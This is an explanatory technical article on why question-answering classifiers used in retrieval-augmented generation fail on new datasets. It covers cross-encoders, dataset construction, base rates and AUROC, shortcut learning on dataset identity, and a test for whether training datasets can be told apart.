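# Why question-answering classifiers fail on new datasets, and how to test whether they learned the task or the dataset

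## The classifiers, the question sets and the scores

A question-answering classifier is a model that judges a question, or a question together with some text, without answering it. It outputs a label or a score, which might indicate that a question needs facts from two places, that a set of passages doesn't contain the answer, or that an answer is wrong. Developers use these classifiers in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. They usually train the classifiers on public question-answering datasets, where the labels already exist or can be derived from how the dataset was built.

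A classifier can score well on questions held out from its training dataset and badly on a dataset that somebody else built. It may have learned the property its developers wanted, or it may have learned to recognise a question's source, topic or wording, if these correlated with the label. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of the models, the datasets and the scores.

### From two texts to one score

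A cross-encoder processes two texts, such as a question and a passage, together in one pass and outputs a score or label for the pair. Researchers usually build one by fine-tuning BERT, a pre-trained language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on labelled examples of the new task.

The input is a single sequence: a special classification marker, the question cut into word pieces, a separator, the passage, and another separator. Each piece enters the model as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the piece itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the question or the passage. The sequence then passes through 12 layers in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention recomputes the vector at each position as a weighted mixture of the vectors at all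 positions. Because the question and passage share one sequence, a place name in the passage can change the vector for "where" in the question from the first layer onwards, and vice versa.

After the last layer, the vector C at the classification marker serves as a summary of the pair. A classification head, which is one new matrix of weights W, converts it into probabilities by computing softmax(CWᵀ). For a yes-or-no task on the smaller BERT, the head adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to the 110 million already present. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, write for a relevance classifier as

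$$L = -\sum_{j \in \text{pos}} \log(s_j) - \sum_{j \in \text{neg}} \log(1 - s_j)$$

where s_j is the probability that the model assigns to "relevant" for pair j. A relevant pair that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; the same pair at 0.1 adds 2.3. All the weights move to reduce the total, the pre-trained ones along with the new head. The formula contains the label and the score and nothing else. Any feature of the two texts that brings the sum down will do, whether or not it has anything to do with what the label is supposed to mean.

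These models also need relatively little training data. Nogueira and Cho's larger model beat the best earlier system on MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with human relevance labels, after training on 100,000 question-passage pairs, less than 0.3% of the available training data. The format has hardly changed since. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) describes a small cross-encoder with the same layout that re-ranks physics papers.

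The main alternative for scoring pairs is a bi-encoder, which turns each text into a vector separately and compares the two vectors with a dot product. In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder from BERT. When picking the right reply in a conversation from 20 options, the cross-encoder was right 84.8% of the time and the bi-encoder 81.7%. But cross-encoders are slower because they have to process every pair afresh, whereas a bi-encoder's passage vectors can be computed and stored in advance. Systems therefore tend to run a cross-encoder on a short list of candidates.

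Most cross-encoders in retrieval score one passage at a time, so they are poorly suited to judging whether several passages together are enough to answer a question. The passage-level baseline in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026), for example, receives no training signal about combinations of passages. To judge a set, a model needs the whole set in its input. Nogueira and Cho capped the question and passage together at 512 word pieces. A question with twenty paragraphs will not fit within that limit, so researchers working with such inputs use models built for long texts.

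Two other kinds of classifier look similar. One takes only the question, which BERT accepts as a pair whose second text is empty, and the rest of the method stays the same. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to predict from a question's wording whether it needs two, three or four steps. That is a reasonable task for a question-only model, but it can't be expected to judge whether passages contain the answer, because it never receives them.

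The other is a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model that is left unchanged. A researcher runs a text through the model, records the vector h at some layer, and fits a classifier to many such vectors. The classifier is often just σ(w·h + b), a weighted sum converted to a value between 0 and 1. Only w and b change during training. A probe can therefore pick up only what the language model already represents in a usable form, while fine-tuning can build new features to suit the labels. Devlin and colleagues caution that the vector at BERT's classification marker is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, so a probe at that position uses quite different information from a fine-tuned cross-encoder. Much of the recent evidence about transfer between datasets comes from probes and applies to cross-encoders only by analogy.

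### Four things to judge

The target property is whatever the classifier is meant to judge. Four are common.

A multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more passages, and its number of hops is the number of separate look-ups it needs. A system can use a predicted hop count to decide how many passages to fetch. Adaptive-RAG similarly uses a question's predicted complexity to choose between no retrieval, one round and several. The benefit of using hop counts is uncertain. When Iratni and colleagues fetched exactly as many passages as the question had hops, exact-match accuracy on one multi-hop set was 12.8%, even with the true hop count supplied, compared with 14.1% when they always fetched five. Fetching fewer passages left out needed ones that the retriever had ranked lower, such as fourth. Their gains came from fetching a longer list first and having a language model choose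 the predicted number of passages from it.

A question is answerable if it can be answered from the text supplied with it. Systems use answerability to decide when to abstain, because a system that finds no answer in its documents should say so rather than guess.

Evidence sufficiency is whether a set of passages together contains everything needed to derive the answer. For a single passage, this is the same as answerability. It differs from relevance when there are several passages, because all of them may be on topic while the set still lacks a necessary link. *EidosDoc* (2026) includes sufficiency in its cross-encoder's training labels, grading text 0.5 if it supplies only some of the necessary evidence and 0 if it is irrelevant. Systems that retrieve in rounds use sufficiency to decide when to stop. *GRITHopper* (Erker, Reimers and Gurevych, 2025) reports results for BeamRetriever, a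 cross-encoder that adds passages one at a time. On a multi-hop set, it put the right passage first more than 80% of the time on average, but this fell to 38% when it also had to decide when to stop.

An answer-correctness classifier predicts whether a proposed answer to a question is right. Its second text includes the proposed answer, often with a reference answer or the evidence. Developers use these classifiers to grade systems and to discard bad outputs before a user sees them. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a prompted language model to grade each response as correct, abstaining or hallucinated.

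The running example is evidence sufficiency, the task of deciding whether a set of passages is enough to answer a question. If the question is what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died, the passages must establish that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Removing the first fact changes the correct label from yes to no, even though the question is the same and nearly all the surrounding text could be too.

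### Where the questions come from

Six question sets supply much of the training and test data for such tasks. Their makers had different aims, and the most important difference between the sets is what the question writers could see as they wrote.

The people who wrote the questions for SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA could see the text. SQuAD 2.0 combines the answerable questions from an earlier version with 53,775 unanswerable ones, newly written about the same text. To collect these, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, showed paid crowdworkers a Wikipedia article and asked them to write up to five questions per paragraph that could not be answered from that paragraph. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw the existing answerable questions as examples to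 imitate. The researchers checked 100 of the new questions by hand and found that 7 were answerable.

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that needed both. In most pairs, the opening paragraph of one article linked to the other article. For a smaller share, they drew two entries from one of 42 hand-made lists of similar things and asked for a question comparing them. The dataset has about 113,000 questions. To make the reading harder, they added eight distractor paragraphs to each pair, which resemble the question but aren't needed to answer it. They found these with tf-idf, a keyword search that gives rare words more weight. No question is deliberately unanswerable, because both needed paragraphs are always among the ten.

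The questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA come from people who had not seen a passage. Natural Questions uses real Google searches of eight words or more. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) paired each question with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and an annotator marked the part of the page that answers it or recorded that there is none, so the dataset has negatives that nobody had to write. But annotators also recorded "no answer" when the required information was spread across many paragraphs of the page, and when the question was ambiguous or rested on a false assumption. A page labelled "no answer" may therefore still be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

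TriviaQA's 95,956 questions come from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected the evidence afterwards, from a web search and from the Wikipedia pages of people and things mentioned in the questions. They kept only the documents that contained the answer string, so the dataset has no negative examples, and its positive examples are only presumed to answer the question. For example, a document can contain the answer *The Guns of Navarone* without mentioning the military campaign that the question asks about. On inspection, the evidence answered about 80% of questions in the Wikipedia part and 75% in the web part.

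The questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are built from smaller parts. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated all 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA with a program that filled templates with facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. If the database records that X's mother is Y and that Y's father is Z, one of 28 logical rules gives the fact that X's maternal grandfather is Z, and a template turns it into a question. The distractors are again chosen by tf-idf, then filtered so that they describe the same types of thing as the needed paragraphs.

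Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, chained single-step questions from five existing datasets, joining two when the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. They kept a link only if trained models mostly failed on the later question once that name was blanked out. Crowdworkers who could see the component questions and their paragraphs then rewrote each chain as one natural question of two to four hops. Every question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors are paragraphs needed for other component questions, so they aren't obviously filler. For MuSiQue-Full, Trivedi and colleagues built a second context for each question by picking one component and keeping its answer out of all 20 paragraphs. The question is identical in both copies, so the label depends only on the evidence. Of the six, MuSiQue-Full is the closest to the running example.

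MuSiQue is built from five datasets, including the original SQuAD and Natural Questions. A classifier trained on either of those two has therefore already seen some of MuSiQue's source material, so testing it on MuSiQue can be a smaller change than the different names suggest.

The questions sound like where they came from:

| Question set | A sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | What was the name of the 1937 treaty? | none: the paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it |
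| Natural Questions | can you make and receive calls in airplane mode | no |
| TriviaQA | Who was the female member of the 1980's pop music duo, Eurythmics? | Annie Lennox |
| HotpotQA | Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for? | Sacramento Kings |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | James Hanks |
| MuSiQue | What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | pound sterling |

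Search queries are in lower case and have no question mark. The SQuAD question was written by someone who had read the paragraph, and it makes little sense to anyone who hasn't. Half the words in the trivia question are clues for a contestant, and the 2WikiMultiHopQA question would read the same with any other name at the end. A person who had seen a page of each kind could sort new questions by source fairly well without knowing any of the answers.

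### Base rate, AUROC and shortcut

The base rate is the share of positive labels in a dataset. If "the text suffices" counts as positive, the base rate is 67% in the training part of SQuAD 2.0 and 50% in the development part. It is 49% in Natural Questions, under its annotators' strict rules, and exactly 50% in MuSiQue-Full. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and TriviaQA are nominally 100% positive until someone creates negatives, for instance by deleting a needed paragraph. These rates result from decisions by the people who built the datasets, so they don't measure how often retrieved passages suffice in practice.

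Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate. Iratni and colleagues' hop-count classifier, trained on MuSiQue alone, reached 77.8% accuracy on MuSiQue questions. But 72% of MuSiQue's training questions have two hops. If the test questions kept the same proportions, as the researchers' splitting method was meant to ensure, a program that always answered "two" would score 72%, about six points below the classifier.

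AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Suppose two sufficient sets of passages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two insufficient sets score 0.6 and 0.4. Comparing each sufficient set with each insufficient one gives four pairs. The sufficient set scores higher in two pairs, lower in one, and the same in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random or constant scores give 0.5.

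Each comparison in AUROC is between one positive and one negative, so adding more negatives of the same kind doesn't change the expected value. AUROC also needs no threshold, which is convenient, but a working system has to set one and abstain below it. A classifier can rank the examples of a new dataset well while nearly all of them fall on one side of the old threshold, and AUROC won't show this. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose their models' thresholds on the development set for a similar reason. This worked slightly better than taking the more likely label, which they tentatively attributed to the different proportions of negatives in the training and test data.

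A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the target property. The term "shortcut learning", for a model's reliance on such features, goes back to Geirhos and colleagues (2020), who were writing about deep neural networks in general. Dataset designers were already working against particular shortcuts. SQuAD 2.0's rules for crowdworkers, for example, guard against two. Without them, a model might spot unanswerable questions by how few words they share with the paragraph, or by checking whether the paragraph names the type of thing the question asks for, such as a company.

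The precautions affected the scores. When Rajpurkar and colleagues replaced the handwritten negatives with automatically generated ones, and trained and tested the same three models on those, the best F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) rose by at least 15 points, though the task was nominally the same. No one could have told from the higher score alone that the generated negatives were easier, because the same generator produced the training and test negatives, and any patterns that identified them in training also identified them in the test.

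## How dataset identity comes to predict the label

Developers often train a classifier on several question datasets at once to cover more kinds of questions than any single dataset does. Mixing datasets also lets the classifier learn dataset identity, meaning which dataset an example came from, as far as this can be inferred from its text. Dataset identity is irrelevant to whether some passages answer a question, but in mixed training data it can be one of the best predictors of the label.

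### The best guess on mixed data

Write x for the text of an example, y for its label and d for its dataset. By the law of total probability,

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\,P(y=1 \mid x, d)$$

The first factor is how strongly the text points to each dataset. The second is the probability of a positive label for this text if it came from that dataset. Averaged over the pool, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier outputs the left-hand side. So if the second factor differs between datasets, the best predictor on the pool uses dataset identity. If the text fully determines the label by the same rule in every dataset, the second factor is the same for every d, and knowing the dataset does not improve the prediction.

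When a text makes its dataset obvious, only that dataset's term in the sum matters. Bayes' rule splits the term into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid x,d)}{P(y=0 \mid x,d)} = \log\frac{\pi_d}{1-\pi_d} + \log\frac{P(x \mid y=1,d)}{P(x \mid y=0,d)}$$

Here π_d is the dataset's base rate. The first part is a starting value shared by every example from the dataset. The second is the evidence in each example's text, such as whether the passages contain a needed fact.

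Suppose a pool contains two datasets of 1,000 examples each, with base rates of 80% and 20%. A rule that predicts yes for every example in the first and no for every example in the second gets 800 right in each, so its accuracy is 80% and its AUROC on the pool is 0.80. The pool's overall base rate is 50%, so the rule looks 30 points better than guessing. On a third dataset with a base rate of 50%, the rule still predicts yes or no according to which training set a question resembles. If that resemblance is unrelated to the label, the rule is right half the time. On a dataset that resembles the first but has a base rate of 20%, its accuracy falls to 20%.

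A classifier may have some real skill that its labels don't show. Suppose it also picks up a sign of sufficiency that is right 75% of the time for positives and negatives alike. In the 80% dataset, the odds of a positive start at 4 to 1. A negative sign divides them by three, which leaves 4 to 3, so yes is still the better guess. In the 20% dataset, a positive sign raises the odds from 1 to 4 to only 3 to 4, so no is still the better guess. The most accurate labels on the pool therefore depend only on the dataset, although the sign alone would be right 75% of the time on the third dataset. The predicted probabilities still change with the sign (in the 80% dataset, from 92% when it is positive to 57% when it is negative), so a different threshold could recover some of the skill.

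### Three routes from source to label

Labels can come to depend on the source in three ways. Developers can assign labels by source, pool datasets with different base rates, or use a single dataset whose construction left different traces on its positives and negatives.

Assigning labels by source is the extreme case, because every dataset's base rate is then 0% or 100%. A developer who wants to detect multi-hop questions might label all of HotpotQA positive and all of Natural Questions negative. A classifier could then do very well by relying on formatting, since Natural Questions entries are in lower case and have no question mark. Testing on held-out questions from the same two datasets wouldn't reveal this, because their formatting differs in the same way. Prompt classification has the same problem when a dataset contains only one class.

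Unequal base rates are harder to notice because they can occur even when every label is correct. In a pool of SQuAD 2.0's training set (67% positive) and MuSiQue-Full (50% positive), the odds of a positive label based on the dataset alone are 2 to 1 for a SQuAD question and even for a MuSiQue question.

Model routers provide some current evidence that a query's source can stand in for the property of interest. They are not question-answering classifiers, but they make a similar decision when they predict how hard a query is and send it to a cheap or an expensive language model. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) ran six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. They measured how much a query's source revealed about the chosen model, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means everything. Thirteen of the 14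 settings scored between 0.36 and 0.79. But within a source, the rank correlation between a query's difficulty and the strength of the chosen model was never above 0.21, and it was slightly negative in half the settings.

Some dependence on source is reasonable, since some benchmarks are harder than others. Wang and colleagues also built a router to track difficulty, and it scored 0.36 to 0.48 on the same scale. But its correlation with difficulty within a source was 0.29 to 0.53. They argue that source is easier to predict than difficulty. If most of the mathematics questions in the training data are hard, for example, a router learns to send all mathematics to the strong model, including trivial sums.

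Training on one dataset removes the differences between datasets, but it leaves traces of how each example was constructed, and positives and negatives in the same dataset are usually constructed differently. The mixture formula still holds if we replace d with m, the procedure that produced an example. If one procedure made all the positives and another made all the negatives, a classifier can predict the label by recognising the procedure, just as it can by recognising the dataset when developers assign labels by source.

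A developer might turn HotpotQA into training data for evidence sufficiency by deleting a needed paragraph from half the examples. The positives would then have ten paragraphs and the negatives nine, so a classifier could predict the label by counting paragraphs. Replacing the deleted paragraph with a random one makes the counts equal, but the replacement may be the only paragraph on an unrelated topic. SQuAD 2.0 is less crude, but one group of workers wrote its positives and another, with different instructions, wrote its negatives.

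A trace can be a single word. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) looked for words in multiple-choice options that correlate with whether the option is correct. The strongest were "and", "above" and "may" in RACE, which is taken from examinations, and "a" and "result" in ReClor, which is meant to require logical reasoning. These words have little to do with understanding the passage.

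It isn't always clear whether such a word is a shortcut. Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG*, sorted the 7,727 queries of a routing benchmark into factual questions, multi-hop reasoning questions and requests for summaries. A standard classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for always guessing "factual". It did better than classifiers that used sentence embeddings, and Bansal and Agarwal attribute this to surface keywords such as "summarize" and "compare". A query containing "summarize" probably asks for a summary, so that keyword may be part of the target property. Other keywords may only reflect how the benchmark's writers phrased their queries. Bansal and Agarwal did not test the classifier on queries from outside the benchmark, where the difference would matter.

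### Labels taken from the dataset

Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive-RAG*, openly used dataset membership to fill in missing labels. Their classifier labels each question A for answering without retrieval, B for retrieving once or C for retrieving repeatedly while reasoning. It is a fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million weights, and it receives only the question. No existing dataset had labels of this kind, so they generated them as follows:

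1. Run all three strategies on the question.
2. If the model answers correctly without retrieval, assign A.
3. If it fails without retrieval but succeeds with a single retrieval, assign B.
4. If only repeated retrieval succeeds, assign C.
5. If all three strategies fail, assign B to a question from SQuAD, Natural Questions or TriviaQA, and C to a question from MuSiQue, HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA.

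They added the last step because the outcomes leave many questions without a label, and the way each dataset was built gives a hint. Questions from a dataset designed to need sequential reasoning usually call for repeated retrieval, while a question written about a single document ideally needs only one retrieval. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong. Their description of the implementation differs slightly from this rule. It includes 400 queries labelled by dataset, in addition to outcome-based labels for queries from each dataset, and does not limit the dataset labels to questions that every strategy failed.

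The reported results roughly indicate how much step 5 matters. The figures below are for 500 test questions per dataset, using the smallest answering model. The oracle is an ideal version of the system that always classifies the question correctly.

| Dataset | Correct without retrieval | Correct with oracle | Mean retrieval steps, oracle | Mean retrieval steps, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
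| SQuAD | 5.0% | 38.2% | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Natural Questions | 15.6% | 53.6% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 27.0% | 66.4% | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| MuSiQue | 3.2% | 27.0% | 1.98 | 3.22 |
| HotpotQA | 17.2% | 54.8% | 1.59 | 3.55 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.8% | 59.4% | 1.01 | 2.63 |

Even the oracle answered only half the questions correctly on average. If the training questions were about as hard, roughly half of them, and nearly three-quarters of those from MuSiQue, would have reached step 5 and been labeled by dataset. The outcome-based labels also depend on the source. A question gets label A if the model answers it correctly without retrieval, so the share labeled A would range from about 3% in MuSiQue to 28% in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

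The trained classifier's choices closely follow the division between single-hop and multi-hop datasets. The model could answer about 27% of TriviaQA and 28% of 2WikiMultiHopQA without retrieval, and the oracle used about one step on each. Yet the classifier's choices averaged 1.23 steps on TriviaQA and 2.63 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The comparison is rough because the oracle's average depends on how it handles questions that no strategy answers. On Natural Questions, every figure reported for the adaptive system, including the F1 score and running time, is identical to that for always retrieving once. A classifier that labeled every Natural Questions query B would produce this result.

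These figures don't prove that the classifier recognised datasets. A classifier that counted hops would also send 2WikiMultiHopQA questions to repeated retrieval, because they do have more hops. The three single-hop sets differ from the three multi-hop sets in both hop count and writing style, and Jeong and colleagues trained and tested on the same six datasets.

The classifier's accuracy against outcome-based labels was 54.52% overall (30.52% for A, 66.28% for B and 65.45% for C). Training on outcome-based labels alone raised overall accuracy to 60.30%, and training on dataset labels alone lowered it to 40.00%. So adding the dataset labels made the classifier worse at predicting which strategy would work. Jeong and colleagues kept them because the whole system then answered questions better, which they attribute to covering the hard questions that the outcomes leave unlabelled. That choice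 is reasonable for a system that will serve those six datasets, but the improvement gives little reason to expect the same benefit on a new dataset.

*Hi-Q* (2026) includes a more direct check that uses only one dataset, MuSiQue. It retrained the Adaptive-RAG classifier on 1,417 questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The classifier sent 959 to repeated retrieval, 41 to a single retrieval and none to answering without retrieval. The system's answers matched the reference exactly 26.4% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a policy of always retrieving repeatedly. The difference is small and the training set was modest, but the classifier clearly added nothing over that policy.

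A question-only classifier may have little to learn besides dataset identity. In an example from *Hi-Q*, a question asks when a battle began, but identifies the battle only by its location, the birthplace of the performer of the album *III*. If the first search returns the passages on the album, the performer, the birthplace and the battle, the system can stop. If the passage that names the performer ranks too low to be returned, the system should search again. The question is the same in both cases, so no function of the question alone can give the right decision in both. When the text doesn't determine the label, the second factor in the mixture formula moves towards the dataset's base rate, and the dataset becomes the most useful thing for the classifier to recognise.

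A query classifier from RMIT University in Melbourne may have a similar problem, but the published description doesn't include enough detail to tell. In *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition*, Ran, Alaofi and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier, a logistic regression, on 175,850 queries from four collections: TREC Deep Learning, TREC RAG 2025, Natural Questions and Researchy Questions. They labelled queries that require decomposition as complex and the others as simple. They don't explain how they decided which queries require it or whether they gave whole collections a single label, and they report no accuracy for the classifier.

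The make-up of the pool gives reason to suspect that the classifier learned to recognise the source dataset. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe Researchy Questions as about 100,000 queries with complex information needs, each with sub-questions that GPT-4 generated. If the whole collection went into the training data as complex, it would make up more than half of the pool, and recognising whether a query came from it would be nearly enough to predict the label. The classifier's inputs, a 128-number embedding of the query and 19 linguistic features, would have made that easy. The features included punctuation counts, for example, which could identify Natural Questions queries by their missing question marks. Ran and colleagues eventually used a prompted language model instead of the classifier to decide whether a query needs more than a single Google search, partly on the grounds that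 it copes better with queries unlike the training data.

### Why training settles on the easier feature

The mixture formula accounts for shortcuts that add information. In principle, a careful reader could decide from the passages whether the evidence is sufficient, without knowing the dataset. Dataset identity would then not improve the best possible predictor, but trained models may still rely on it.

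One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simpler functions early in training. Once a simple function predicts most labels, much less gradient remains to move the network toward a better one. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the classifier's raw score is s − y, where s is the predicted probability and y is the label. A positive example that a shortcut has already brought to 0.9 therefore produces a gradient only a fifth as large as one still at 0.5.

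Puli, Zhang and colleagues show that the problem can persist however long training goes on (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023). They generated examples with 300 numbers each. One number was the true label, +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut ten times as large, whose sign agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. The other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified all of the training examples correctly but less than 40% of the test examples. A model that used only the true label would have classified every example in both sets correctly.

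An example's margin is its label (+1 or −1) times the model's raw output, so it is positive when the model is right and grows with confidence. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so the weights never quite stop changing during training. For linear models on data that a linear rule can separate, the weights are known to approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Keeping the weights small favours large features, because a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut, which is ten times as large as the true feature, adds as much margin as a weight of 1 on the true feature.

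The shortcut gets about 100 of the 1,000 training examples wrong. The model in effect memorises these examples by fitting their random noise. With enough noise features, this takes less total weight than relying on the true feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the model depends more on the shortcut than on the true feature if the shortcut is large enough, there is enough noise, and fewer than a tenth of the training examples contradict the shortcut. The memorised noise does not help on new examples that contradict the shortcut, and accuracy on these was about 30% in their experiment.

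Their proof covers only linear models, although they found the same dependence in experiments with neural networks. Dataset identity plausibly resembles the large feature, because letter case, punctuation, phrasing and topic all indicate it in nearly every example, while a sufficient set of passages may differ from an insufficient one by a single name in one paragraph. This is only an analogy for fine-tuned cross-encoders, since the theorem does not cover them.

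Shinoda and colleagues fine-tuned more realistic models, BERT and RoBERTa, though to find or choose answers instead of scoring a pair. For the models that mark an answer in a passage, they built training sets in which three shortcuts all worked: the answer was in the first sentence, in the sentence most similar to the question, and the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date. They then tested the models on questions where only one shortcut worked. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models did best where the first-sentence shortcut worked, and most of that gain came in the first several hundred training steps.

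On multiple-choice questions, the models at first relied more on how many words an option shared with the passage and question, but by the end of training they relied more on tell-tale words in the options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that self-attention may let these models detect shared words from the start, whereas they need hundreds of training steps to gather statistics on a particular word. How easy a cue is to learn therefore depends on the pre-trained model as well as the data.

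To measure how easily a model learns each shortcut, they trained it on growing portions of a dataset and added up the bits it needed to encode the labels of each next portion. A smaller total means faster learning. On Natural Questions, BERT needed 6.3 kilobits for data with the first-sentence shortcut and about 12 for data with either of the other shortcuts. On RACE, it needed 0.5 kilobits for the tell-tale word and 4.2 for word overlap. The only exception to the expected order was RoBERTa on SQuAD, which learned fastest from similar sentences.

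They also varied the share of training examples in which a shortcut failed. BERT did equally well on questions where the first-sentence shortcut worked and questions where it failed once 70% of the training examples contradicted it. The share needed was 80% for the tell-tale word and 90% for word overlap. The more learnable shortcuts were therefore easier to train away, but even for them an equal mix left a gap. For the similar-sentence and answer-type shortcuts, almost no proportion closed the gap. If dataset identity behaves the same way, a few examples in each dataset that go against its usual label are unlikely to be enough to train it away.

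### A bound on the error elsewhere

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a classifier from one dataset can do on another. Call the source dataset S and the target dataset T, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on each. For every h in a class of classifiers H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

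$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(U_S,U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error on the source dataset, which developers normally report.

The second term, half the divergence, measures how much the two datasets differ for classifiers in H. It is the largest gap between how often two classifiers in H disagree on source text and how often the same two disagree on target text, estimated here from unlabelled samples U_S and U_T. In the example with base rates of 80% and 20%, the rule that recognises the dataset and a perfect classifier disagree on 20% of the pool and 50% of the third dataset. The gap is 30 percentage points, so the second term is at least 0.3, apart from sampling error.

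The square-root term allows for such sampling error and depends on m', the number of unlabelled examples from each dataset, and V, the VC dimension of H. V measures how flexible H is. It is the largest number of examples that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the two datasets that any single classifier in H can achieve. The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves this minimum. On the source, the rate at which the two disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. On the target, their disagreement rate can be higher by at most half the divergence. Adding the second classifier's target error gives the bound on h's target error.

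Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of the divergence, based on single classifiers, without any task labels. They mark source texts 0 and target texts 1, then find the classifier in H that separates them best. The divergence is 2(1 − e), where e is the sum of that classifier's error rates on the two sides. Guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 2. If H includes a classifier that always gives the same answer, the divergence in the bound is at least as large as this simpler one. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time on each side gives a divergence of at least 1.6, which adds at least 0.8 to the bound. With a source error of 5%, the bound then allows a target error of 85% or more, compared with 50% for flipping a coin.

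A classifier may still transfer well when the bound is high, because the divergence is calculated from the worst pair of classifiers in H, which may not include the trained one. For example, a classifier that ignores case, punctuation and topic could transfer perfectly between datasets that readers can easily tell apart by those features.

The bound is also too loose to be much use numerically for a model the size of BERT. If the VC dimension is anywhere near the number of weights, 110 million, then the square-root term exceeds 600 with 100,000 unlabelled examples from each dataset, even though an error rate can't exceed 1.

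Estimating λ requires labels from the target dataset, and λ can be low even when the two datasets disagree about what the label means. For instance, Natural Questions treats information spread over many paragraphs as "no answer", whereas MuSiQue-Full treats facts from several paragraphs as sufficient. A flexible enough class of classifiers contains one that recognises the dataset and applies the matching convention, so its error is low on both datasets and λ is low. But a classifier trained on only one of them has no way to learn the other's convention.

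## Testing whether the datasets can be told apart

A developer can check whether dataset identity is available as a shortcut by training a second classifier on the same texts to predict each text's dataset instead of the target property. If this classifier can identify the source of new examples, the original classifier could have used the same information.

### The procedure

1. Draw the same number of examples from each dataset and, where possible, the same number of positives and negatives within each. Otherwise the classifier could score well by always naming the largest dataset, or by judging the target property when one dataset has more positives.
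2. Hold out a test set. SQuAD has several questions on each paragraph, so all questions about one article should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier could recognise articles from training.
3. Replace the labels with dataset names and train, preferably starting from the same pre-trained model as the classifier under investigation.
4. Compare accuracy on the test set with chance, which is 1/N for N datasets of equal size. With 1,000 test examples from each of two datasets, the standard error at chance is about 1.1 percentage points, so even 55% is clear evidence of a difference.
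5. As a control, divide a single dataset at random into N parts and repeat the test. The parts have no real differences, so accuracy should be at chance. A higher score points to a fault, such as test examples that are also in the training set.

A high score on the full text doesn't reveal which traces identify the datasets. Repeating the test on reduced inputs narrows this down:

| Input | What the classifier can still use |
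|---|---|
| Question and passages | Everything |
| Question alone | The question's topic, wording and formatting |
| Question with names masked ("What currency is used where PERSON died?") | Sentence patterns, and topics that don't depend on names |
| Topic category alone | Subject matter |
| Word counts and the first two words | Length and the type of question |

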